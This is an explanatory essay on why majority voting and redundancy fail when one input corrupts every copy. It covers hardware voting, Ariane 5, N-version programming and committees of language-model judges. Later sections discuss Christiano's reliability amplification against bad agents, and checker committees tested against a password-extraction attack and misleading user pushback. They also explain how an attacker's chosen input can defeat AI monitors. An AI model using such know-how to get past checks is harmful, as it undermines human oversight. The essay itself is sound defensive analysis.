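# Why redundancy and majority checks fail against inputs that corrupt every copy in the same way

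## What is a majority check supposed to protect against?

In engineering, redundancy means including more of a component than a system needs, so that the system keeps working when one fails. In the simplest form, a spare takes over when the main unit stops. In a more demanding form, several components do the same job at once and their outputs are compared. These components are called copies (or replicas), and a majority check is a rule that accepts the output that more than half of them produce. The check needs at least three copies to be useful, because when two copies give different outputs, there is an error but no way to tell which copy is wrong. This is why an old adage recommends going to sea with one chronometer or three, but never two.

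Designers first built a majority check into a computer in the 1950s. The technique has since spread to satellites, aircraft controls and, more recently, systems made of language models, the programs that generate text in AI assistants. Basic probability is enough to show why it works well against parts that wear out or break at random.

### Two out of three

The computer that steered the Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo Moon flights, used this method. IBM built it with three identical channels of logic, each divided into seven modules. After each module, voting circuits compared the three results and passed the majority value to the next stage. The computer could therefore tolerate one faulty module, or several at once if no two were in the same stage. Detectors reported any module whose output disagreed with the others, so that technicians could replace it before launch. The design needed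 about 3.4 times as many parts as a single-channel machine. The engineers estimated from calculations and simulations that the computer had a 99.6% chance of running for 250 hours without failure, compared with 95.5% for the equivalent logic without redundancy.

The name for this design is triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived how much it gains. Let e be the probability that a single copy gives a wrong output. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail or if all three do. For exactly two failures there are three possibilities, one for each copy that might be the survivor, and each has probability e × e × (1 − e). All three copies fail with probability e × e × e. Adding these up gives

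P(vote wrong) = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

If each copy fails 1% of the time, the first term is 0.000297 and the second is 0.000001. The vote fails in about 0.03% of cases, or once in about 3,400 instead of once in 100. The formula assumes that the voting circuit never fails and that two failed copies produce the same wrong output. The second assumption is always true when the output is a single binary digit. When many outputs are possible, two failed copies may well disagree, which at least reveals a fault.

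| Failure rate of one copy | Failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | failures about 330 times rarer |
| 1% | 0.03% | about 34 times rarer |
| 10% | 2.8% | about 3.6 times rarer |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 60% | 64.8% | failures more frequent |

Voting thus improves reliability only when the components are already reliable, and otherwise reduces it. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that designers should vote on small modules rather than whole computers. Suppose a computer has to run for as long as its average time to failure. On the usual model of random breakdown, it has a 37% chance of lasting that long, and a vote among three such computers would lower the chance to 31%. If the designer instead divides the computer into 60 modules, triplicates each and votes after each, the chance rises to 95%, because a small module is very reliable over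 the same period. The Saturn computer, with its seven stages, follows the same principle.

All of this depends on independent failure, which Lyons and Vanderkulk explicitly assume: one copy's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. We can multiply e by e to find how often two copies fail together only if this holds. If three copies with a 1% failure rate always failed at the same moments, the vote would also fail 1% of the time, as often as a single copy.

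### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used the same arithmetic to study how likely a group is to choose the correct one of two answers by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that the voters err independently. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the jury grows.

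The effect is considerable even for mediocre voters. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When the theorem's first condition fails, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and the best jury is one person. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a jury of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

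This theorem makes large numbers of voters look persuasive, but it is easy to remember its conclusion and forget its conditions. Independence is the more fragile condition, since people who have read the same newspaper or heard the same witness may share a mistake. The accuracy condition is also a problem, because the theorem gives each voter one fixed chance of being right, whereas a real voter's chance depends on the question.

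### Byzantine faults

A simple vote needs a central component that receives every output. Computers that must reach a common decision by exchanging messages have no such component, and a faulty computer may send different values to different peers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after an allegory about generals who must agree on whether to attack a city while some of them are traitors. Suppose there are nine generals, of whom four favour attack and four favour retreat. The ninth, a traitor, tells the first four that he votes for attack and the other four that he votes for retreat. Each group counts five votes for its own plan, so four generals attack while the other four retreat.

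Robert Shostak, Marshall Pease and Leslie Lamport worked out how many machines a group needs to withstand this, starting in 1978 with a NASA-sponsored project at SRI International. If f machines may be faulty, the group needs at least 3f + 1, which means four for one fault and seven for two. (Signatures that no machine can forge relax the requirement.) Without such signatures, three machines cannot handle even one fault. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. If one lieutenant received "attack" and hears from the other that the order was "retreat", he cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or his colleague is lying. With a third lieutenant, each has three reports to compare. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two correct reports out of three, and if the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants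 all have the same three reports and so make the same choice.

Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees correct operation whatever the f faulty machines do, even if an enemy controls them. But the guarantee requires a limit on how many machines are faulty, regardless of the cause. If an input corrupts every machine that reads it, and all n machines read it, then f equals n. The requirement n ≥ 3f + 1 becomes n ≥ 3n + 1, which no number of machines can satisfy. Adding machines doesn't help, because each new one reads the same input and becomes faulty too.

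Arguably, a machine that correctly follows its program on a bad input is not faulty, but the protocol does not protect against the bad input under that reading either. It guarantees only that healthy machines will agree on a value, not that the value is true. If they all start from the same false reading, a protocol working as designed will lead them to agree on it.

### Common-mode failure

Engineers use the term common-mode failure when several copies fail together from one shared cause. The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is a well-documented example. The rocket had two identical units, running identical software, to measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran in parallel, ready to take over at once. Both had stopped by about 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, and within seconds the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

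The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, set up by the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES, found in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) that the software in each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one. The number was too large to fit. Much of the software came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose slower horizontal motion early in flight had never produced such a value, and the calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The error shut down the standby unit and, one 72-millisecond data cycle later, the active unit. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern that the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

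The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board described both units as still healthy when they were switched off. It traced the decision to shut a unit down on any error to the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only random hardware failures. That decision makes sense for a random failure, because the other unit is almost certainly sound, but a design error present in both units shuts down both. The corrections listed in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a summary of the findings, included a change to the shutdown rule and a review of how the rocket manages double failures.

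Ariane 5 had a standby unit and no majority check, but a third identical unit would not have saved it, because the same software on the same trajectory would have failed on the same number. The obvious remedy is to use different software in each unit. This assumes that separately written programs fail independently, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in a well-known experiment in the 1980s.

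Maintenance can also cause a shared fault, which can defeat a two-out-of-three vote by affecting only two of the copies. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a flight from Perpignan on which two of an Airbus A320's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, stopped moving at about 32,000 feet. Water had entered both sensors during a rinse three days earlier and had frozen.

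### Votes among AI systems

Developers of AI systems use majority checks in several forms. One form, called self-consistency, needs only one model. A program asks the model the same question many times and takes the most frequent final answer. The model's reasoning can differ each time because it builds its answer piece by piece and usually chooses each piece partly at random. Accidental mistakes tend to produce many different wrong answers, while sound reasoning leads to the same answer.

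Other developers use models as judges, to grade another model's work or decide whether a request is harmful. A panel of several judges is meant to reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks. In other systems, several agents (models that carry out tasks with some autonomy) answer the same question and then vote, sometimes after reading and criticising one another's answers. Some proposals for AI safety borrow directly from Byzantine fault tolerance. They would have several AI modules check one another, so that no single errant or deceptive module could control the whole system.

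Here, a committee is a set of models whose outputs are combined by a vote. It is homogeneous if its members are all the same model or come from the same model family, and mixed otherwise. The most homogeneous committee consists of repeated samples from a single model, which differ only in their random draws. Even the members of a mixed committee usually receive the same question and supporting documents.

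### Faults in a copy and faults in the input

A majority check protects against faults inside one copy, such as a burnt-out transistor or an unlucky random draw, because the other copies do not share the fault and can outvote it. A fault carried by the input reaches every copy at once. On Ariane 5, the input was accurate flight data that the software could not handle. For a committee of language models, it might be a document containing a false claim, worded so that models tend to treat it as true. A majority check compares the copies' outputs with one another without checking them against anything else, so it can expose this kind of fault only if enough copies happen to respond to the input correctly.

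The designers of the Saturn computer dealt with the two problems separately. Voting circuits handled broken logic. But all three channels used the same accelerometers to measure the rocket's velocity. Voting could not have corrected for a stuck accelerometer, because three working channels would have computed the same wrong course and the detectors would have found no disagreement. The program therefore compared each change in measured velocity with the change predicted from the rocket's acceleration a moment before. An unchanging reading during powered flight counted as a sign of failure, and if a reading fell outside the permitted band, the program substituted a value from a stored flight profile. This procedure did not identify the source of an error, but it kept a gross measurement error from causing an equally large steering error.

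## Why does voting stop helping when every copy receives the same bad input?

The formula for a two-out-of-three vote assigns the same error rate, e, to every input. This is reasonable for a part that burns out at random, because the numbers passing through it have little effect on its chance of failing. But a program or a language model may handle most inputs almost perfectly and fail on a few almost every time. Let the failure probability p(x) be the chance that a single copy fails when it receives input x. For a language model, p(x) is the share of wrong answers it would give if asked question x many times, with fresh random draws each time.

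Once x is fixed, repeated samples from one model differ only in their random draws, which are independent. The formula therefore still holds for that input, with p(x) in place of e:

P(vote of three fails on x) = 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³.

### One half as the dividing line

Subtracting p from this expression gives the change that voting brings about, and the result factors neatly:

3p² − 2p³ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

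The first two factors are never negative, so the sign depends on the third. Three copies fail less often than one if p(x) is below one half, and more often if it is above.

Suppose p(x) is 0.3. A vote of three fails with probability 3 × 0.09 − 2 × 0.027 = 0.216, or 21.6%. A vote of eleven fails if six or more copies fail, which happens 7.8% of the time. If p(x) is 0.9 instead, the vote of three fails with probability 2.43 − 1.458 = 0.972, or 97.2%, and the vote of eleven fails 99.97% of the time.

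| p(x), one copy | Vote of three fails | Vote of eleven fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |

With very many copies, as in Condorcet's theorem, the outcome of the vote depends only on whether p(x) is above or below one half. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that adding copies two at a time never raises the failure probability where p(x) is below one half and never lowers it where p(x) is above. For identical programs with no randomness, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so voting changes nothing. In the case of Ariane 5, p(x) was 1 for both units on the rocket's flight path.

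The threshold of one half is exact only if the failed copies all give the same wrong output. Self-consistency selects the most frequent answer, even if that answer has no majority. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a very large vote under this rule settles on the single most probable answer, right or wrong. A correct answer can therefore win with much less than half the votes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which the correct answer appears only 20% of the time but wins because the other answers all differ from one another. The worst case is therefore the one with two possible answers. An attacker can create it by arguing for one particular false claim in a document, which tends to push every misled copy toward the same wrong answer.

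Voting can also do harm on ordinary questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions to two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and sampled at least 64 answers to each question. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal. On the worst-affected question, voting lowered Qwen's chance of a correct answer by 47 percentage points. Both models were weak on this test, and Llama did little better than guessing, so voting would presumably do harm on fewer questions with a stronger model. Some questions also lay so close to the threshold that sampling luck could have decided whether the vote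 helped.

### The same average, two different results

Suppose two systems each have an average failure rate of 1% for a single copy. In system A, the probability p(x) that a copy fails on input x is 1% for every input. In system B, p(x) is 90% on one input in a hundred and about 0.1% on the rest. Testing a single copy of each on random inputs would show the same failure rate.

With three copies, system A fails 0.03% of the time. For system B, the one bad input in a hundred contributes 0.01 × 0.972 = 0.00972 to the failure rate, and the other 99 contribute about 0.000003. The total is 0.97%, so using three copies instead of one removes about 3% of the failures.

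The gap widens with more copies. With eleven, system A fails less than once in a billion inputs. System B's failure rate rises slightly from its level with three copies, back toward 1%, because its vote now fails almost every time on the bad inputs. As the number of copies grows without limit, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which p(x) exceeds one half, plus half the share on which it equals exactly one half. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a similar example in which the failure rate reached its minimum at seven copies and then rose.

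### When an attacker chooses the input

These averages weight each input by how often it occurs in ordinary use, but an attacker can send system B the bad input every time. Adding copies then makes the attack more reliable. A single copy fails 90% of the time, a vote of three fails 97.2% of the time, and a vote of eleven fails 99.97% of the time.

Making the bad input rarer would not help against an attacker who can find it by searching. If it came up once in a billion ordinary inputs, no realistic amount of random testing would find it and it would barely affect the average failure rate, but the attacker could still use it to make every copy fail.

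The protection that voting gives against an attacker therefore depends on the highest p(x) the attacker can find. If that is 0.3, a vote among eleven copies cuts the success rate of one attempt from 30% to 7.8%. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. With fresh random draws each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 56% against eleven copies, compared with 97% against a single copy. But if the attacker can find an input with p(x) above one half, every additional pair of copies makes the attack more likely to succeed.

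### Why independently made versions fail together

N-version programming aims to avoid this by using separately written programs instead of identical copies. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this approach by imagining all the programmers who could write a program to a given specification, and treating each version as a random pick from the programs they would produce. p(x) is then the share of those programs that fail on input x.

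Because the picks are independent, two versions both fail on a particular input with probability p(x) × p(x). The rate at which they fail together in use is the average of this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

P(both fail) = mean of p(x)².

If the two versions failed independently in use, the answer would be the square of the mean. The difference between these two quantities is the variance of p(x), which measures how much p(x) differs from one input to another:

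mean of p(x)² = (mean of p(x))² + variance of p(x).

The variance of p(x) is positive unless p(x) is the same on every input. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately written versions fail together more often than they would by chance, even though no programmer copied another and the versions fail independently on any given input.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with coins. Suppose that two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and that the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together (0.16 + 0.36)/2, or 26%, of the time. This is one percentage point more than the 25% expected if the coins were independent, and the difference equals the variance in the probability of tails across the two conditions.

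In system B the effect is far larger. The mean of p(x)² is about 0.0081, while the square of the mean is 0.0001, so two copies fail together 81 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If one copy has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input is about 81% instead of 1%, because the first failure makes it very likely that the input is one of the bad ones.

Eckhardt and Lee argued that even very reliable versions may not be close to independent, because independence depends on how much p(x) varies across inputs, not on how low it is on average. They also thought that a constant p(x) was unlikely in most applications. Under their theorem, versions can still be independent if p(x) differs only on inputs that never occur in use, because those inputs have no weight in the average. An attacker can still send such inputs, so versions could pass every statistical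 test of independence on ordinary inputs and yet all fail on one that only an attacker would send.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of p(x), so they made up a plausible distribution to see how much assuming independence could mislead designers. On about 99% of the inputs, no version failed, and on any other input, at most 10% of the versions failed. A designer who assumed independence would use five versions to get the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but would actually need seventeen. Voting helped on every difficult input in this example, though much less than the designer would have expected.

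The model draws all versions from one population. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a 1989 refinement in which different development methods make different inputs difficult. If one method produces programs that fail 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and a second method does the reverse, a program of each kind will both fail 24% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. In principle, then, diversity can do better than independence in ordinary use, but an attacker would still look for an input that is difficult for both programs.

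### How correlation limits a large vote

Another way to describe the same problem uses the correlation between copies. Suppose there are N copies with an average failure rate of p, and let r be the average correlation between the failures of two of them. If r is 0, the failures are uncorrelated, and if r is 1, the copies always fail together. The share of copies that fail will vary from one occasion to the next. To find its variance, add N terms of p(1 − p), one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of rp(1 − p), one for each ordered pair, then divide by N²:

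variance of the share that fail = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* to explain why a group of language-model agents can converge on the same mistake. If r is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as N grows, and the share of failed copies settles at p. If r is positive, the variance approaches p(1 − p)r and goes no lower.

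In system B, r is about 0.81. The variance is 0.0099 for one copy, 0.0086 for three and 0.0082 for eleven, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.0080. Eleven independent copies would reduce it to 0.0009. By this measure, no number of copies in system B is worth more than about 1.2 independent ones.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that when a program calls one language model repeatedly, r equals the variance of p(x) divided by p(1 − p). The floor p(1 − p)r is therefore the variance of p(x). Eckhardt and Lee found the same quantity when they compared joint failures with chance.

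The floor does not determine how often the vote itself will fail. That depends on which inputs lie above one half, and a single correlation figure does not identify them. Liu does offer a practical test for binary decisions, which requires only two calls per question on a set of questions with known answers. A vote of three is certain to beat a single call on average if the two calls disagree in correctness more than twice as often as they are both wrong. System A passes easily, since exactly one call is wrong on 1.98% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.01%. In system B the figures are 0.38% and 0.81%, so the test gives no assurance. (Voting does help system B a little, but other systems with the same two figures would get worse.)

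In Liu's experiments on two benchmarks of yes-or-no language tasks, one model was less accurate than another on a single call but overtook it after voting. The ranking can change because voting removes errors that vary from call to call but leaves those that recur. Such tests are useful for deciding whether to pay for more calls, but they cover only inputs like those in the test set, so they show little about inputs that an attacker might construct.

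### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a form of voting to make AI agents more trustworthy. He was working on a plan to build a capable agent by combining many weaker ones. If an answer from such an agent depends on ten subtasks, and each has a 1% chance of going to a weaker agent that behaves badly, the whole answer is at risk almost 10% of the time. Several rounds of combination could make failure almost certain. Christiano therefore wanted a step that would restore reliability between rounds, and he called it reliability amplification.

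The system draws three agents at random. They talk, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for any proposals it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Let e be the chance that a randomly drawn agent is bad. If all three are good, the chosen action is good. If two or three are bad, the scheme may well fail, but the probability of drawing that many bad agents is 3e² − 2e³, the usual formula for a two-out-of-three vote.

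The difficult case is one bad agent and two good ones, which occurs with a probability of about 3e. If the system picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about e. The scheme helps only if the good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they always succeed, the failure probability falls from e to the order of e², as in an ordinary vote of three. If they succeed only some of the time, it falls by a constant factor, and Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would bring larger gains.

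Voting on actions is harder than checking a calculation, where all sound copies produce the same answer. Christiano gave the example of an agent that picks at random among 99 good actions and one bad one. If copies that choose different good actions cannot agree, there may be no way to tell the good actions from the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because in a group of three, a bad agent much cleverer than the other two could steer them toward an action whose flaws they cannot see. When the task takes many steps, choosing one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent knows how to finish.

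Christiano used "good agent" to mean one that behaves well on every input. Failures therefore occur only when the random draw produces a bad agent, so p(x) is at most e on every input. If e is small, p(x) is always well below one half, and voting can help on every input.

One reader of the proposal objected that the scheme would make matters worse on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. The arithmetic supports this when p(x) is above one half. The same reader asked why failure should be independent of the input. Another asked whether the method relied on independent results, since three identical agents seemed no more useful than one. Christiano agreed, and pointed out that his definition required good behaviour on all inputs. He treated inputs that make an otherwise good agent fail as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

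His argument is valid under its assumption, but that assumption excludes the inputs an attacker would look for. Bahuguna's results suggest that the assumption also fits language models poorly, because the same model could be nearly always right on one question and nearly always wrong on another.

### Can identical checkers make bad outputs arbitrarily rare?

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper by Watts and Sokol from August 2026, describes a system in which one model generates an output and n checkers each decide whether it is acceptable. The checkers are copies of one language model and differ only in their random draws. If at least k approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator produces a new one and the process repeats. Watts and Sokol claim this can in principle make bad outputs arbitrarily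 rare, with a failure rate that falls exponentially as the amount of checking increases.

The proof requires that, of all the outputs the generator might produce, the one most likely to be approved is safe. This is less demanding than requiring checkers to be right more often than not, because they can be wrong about a bad output most of the time, provided they are even more likely to approve a good one. Suppose a checker approves a bad output 60% of the time and a good one 90% of the time. A simple majority of many checkers would let both through, but a threshold of 75% would almost always block the bad output.

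If the condition fails, adding checkers cannot make the system safe. Suppose that checkers approve every safe output 90% of the time, but that one output in 10,000 is harmful and so persuasively worded that they approve it 99% of the time. With 100 checkers and a threshold of 80 approvals, both kinds pass nearly always, so about one released output in 10,000 is still harmful. Raising the threshold to 95 blocks about 94% of the safe outputs and almost none of the harmful ones. Since the system keeps generating until something passes, about one released output in 580 is now harmful. Adding more checkers while still requiring 95% approval would raise the harmful share further. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that no one can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible responses is astronomically large. The condition also has to hold separately for each input, so meeting it for one attack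 does not show that it will hold for the next.

Watts and Sokol's experiments show improvements in two favourable cases. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, then a scripted user insisted on a plausible wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong. In the second, a customer-service chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo had instructions to keep a password secret, and one attack prompt extracted it in 11 of 50 trials, or 22%. Six checkers reduced this to 3.2%. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their formulas reproduce their predicted failure rates only with a threshold of three.

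In both experiments the checkers could tell good outputs from bad ones fairly well. They approved about 21% of bad answers and 73% of good ones in the first experiment, and 18% and 95% in the second. They also had an advantage over the generator. In the algebra experiment they saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's misleading pushback. In the password experiment they did see the attack, but Watts and Sokol had chosen it for its effect on the chatbot and had not tried to mislead the checkers. So neither experiment tested an input that corrupts the generator and all the checkers in the same way.

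Watts and Sokol also estimated the cost of much lower failure rates using two methods, and the gap between the results shows how misleading an average can be. One method assumes that every bad output has the same average chance of approval. With it, they estimate that each tenfold reduction in failures on the algebra problem adds 3.8 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The other method allows some bad outputs to be more convincing than others, which raises the figure to 9.9. Using this method, they estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion is achievable for 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the first task and 160 times in the second.

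Those estimates come from 100 sampled outputs for the algebra problem and 50 for the password attack. If a harmful output appears once in 10,000 generations and nearly every checker accepts it, samples this small would almost certainly miss it. Yet it could cause most of the failures in a system that aims for a failure rate of one in a trillion.

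## Do programs written separately fail separately?

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why separately written programs can fail together more often than chance would predict, but not how much more often they do in practice. Measuring that requires running many such programs for the same task on the same inputs.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program from one specification. The program, part of an imaginary anti-missile system, reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at Virginia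 and eighteen at Irvine each completed a version without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out faults that the versions shared.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a carefully checked reference program. A single wrong value counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per program.

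To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how often programs with these failure rates would fail together by chance. If p₁ to p₂₇ are the failure rates and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P(none) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one program fails is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that that program fails while the other 26 succeed. Subtracting this and the probability that none fails from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recalculates the expected number of coincident failures as about 127 over a million inputs, if the programs fail independently. Random variation would typically move that count by about 11, the square root of 127, in either direction. The actual count was 1,255, about 100 standard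 deviations above the expected count, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

On two of the million test inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.3 failures on average (323 × 936 / 1,000,000).

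Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Because the rest of their code differed, one program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, but all 37 failures occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

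### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of the method. They objected to its casual development process, student programmers, small task and acceptance test of only 200 cases. Avizienis conjectured that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service.

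Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the 200 cases were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, far below the 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they allowed that the UCLA test cases might have been harder. The UCLA experiments had also used students, and one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with no such experience. These replies defend the quality of the programs but don't show how teams of professionals would have done.

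The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that this counts faults in the code, whereas a vote depends on whether the programs fail together. Two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input, and nobody had tested the UCLA programs for that. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did run such a test, on 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence, which seems to settle that narrow question. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, so the six programs had little room to differ.

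Joseph had a better case on the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed and the vote would produce no answer instead of a false one. They replied that a system with no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but many systems can stop safely. Their own 1986 paper describes railway signals near Gothenburg that turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

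Bishop later pointed out that the task itself may exaggerate the problem. The launch program combines many of its conditions with a logical "or", which is true if any of its parts is true. A program that gets one condition wrong will often still produce the right output because another condition is true. The mistake shows only when the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program, so unrelated faults surface together. Bishop estimated that this effect could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, and suggested that the task might be close to a worst case. This is a reason not to apply the 1986 figures to other software, but coincident failures would still defeat a vote on this program's outputs, whatever their cause.

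### The same experiment with coding agents

Coding agents, language models that write and run software, have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

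Most of the 48 programs were very reliable, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very unreliable program accounts for about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. Among the Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 3 expected.

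The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program should find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost on a line, fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

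The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents, though none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition looks hard rather than ambiguous, because as worded it depends only on whether the points fit. Clearer wording might therefore not have prevented the mistake, and the models' overlapping training data may have made it more likely.

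### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed.

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

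Voting cut the average by two-thirds and eliminated the very bad cases. But the number 419 appears in each of the last three rows, and it must refer to almost the same inputs each time. In the published counts, the programs in each language had 419 coincident failures among themselves, while the whole pool had only 429.

The results for triples confirm this. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A triple fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 4,590 triples with exactly two of them and 816 with three, or 5,406 in total. If two other programs share about ten failures of their own, the triples containing both add 46 more. The new total, 5,452, is exactly the number of triples that failed at least once, and the average number of failures per triple is 130.99, which matches the published figure.

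The worst program seems to be one of the 18, because the published correlations are consistent with its 10,469 failures including the 419. In a group of three, the other two programs outvote it on the roughly 10,000 errors it makes alone. If one of them also has the circle fault, the vote still fails on the 419 errors they share.

Of the average program's 387 failures, about 157 therefore fall on the shared inputs (419 × 18/48). Almost all of the other 230 or so are errors that no other program makes on the same input. Voting nearly eliminates those 230 but reduces the 157 only to 131.

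On the shared inputs, a randomly chosen program fails with probability p(x) = 18/48, or 37.5%. A majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails with probability 31.3%. Because p(x) is below one half, larger votes would do better, and a vote of all 48 programs would be right on all 419 inputs. This result depends on how many programs happen to contain the fault. If 30 of the 48 had computed the wrong circle, the full vote would have failed on all 419.

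### Other programs written by models

The launch program is a single task, and Bishop's point about its structure also applies to the 2026 repetition. Two studies from July 2026 used other tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more per problem, including inputs at the limits each problem allows. A program or voting group counted as correct only if it passed them all.

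By this measure, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared each gain with the gain that independent failures would have produced. Three programs achieved 43% of that gain and five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the language helped slightly, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The best pairing of two models reached a reliability of 0.97, just below the 0.98 of the best single model.

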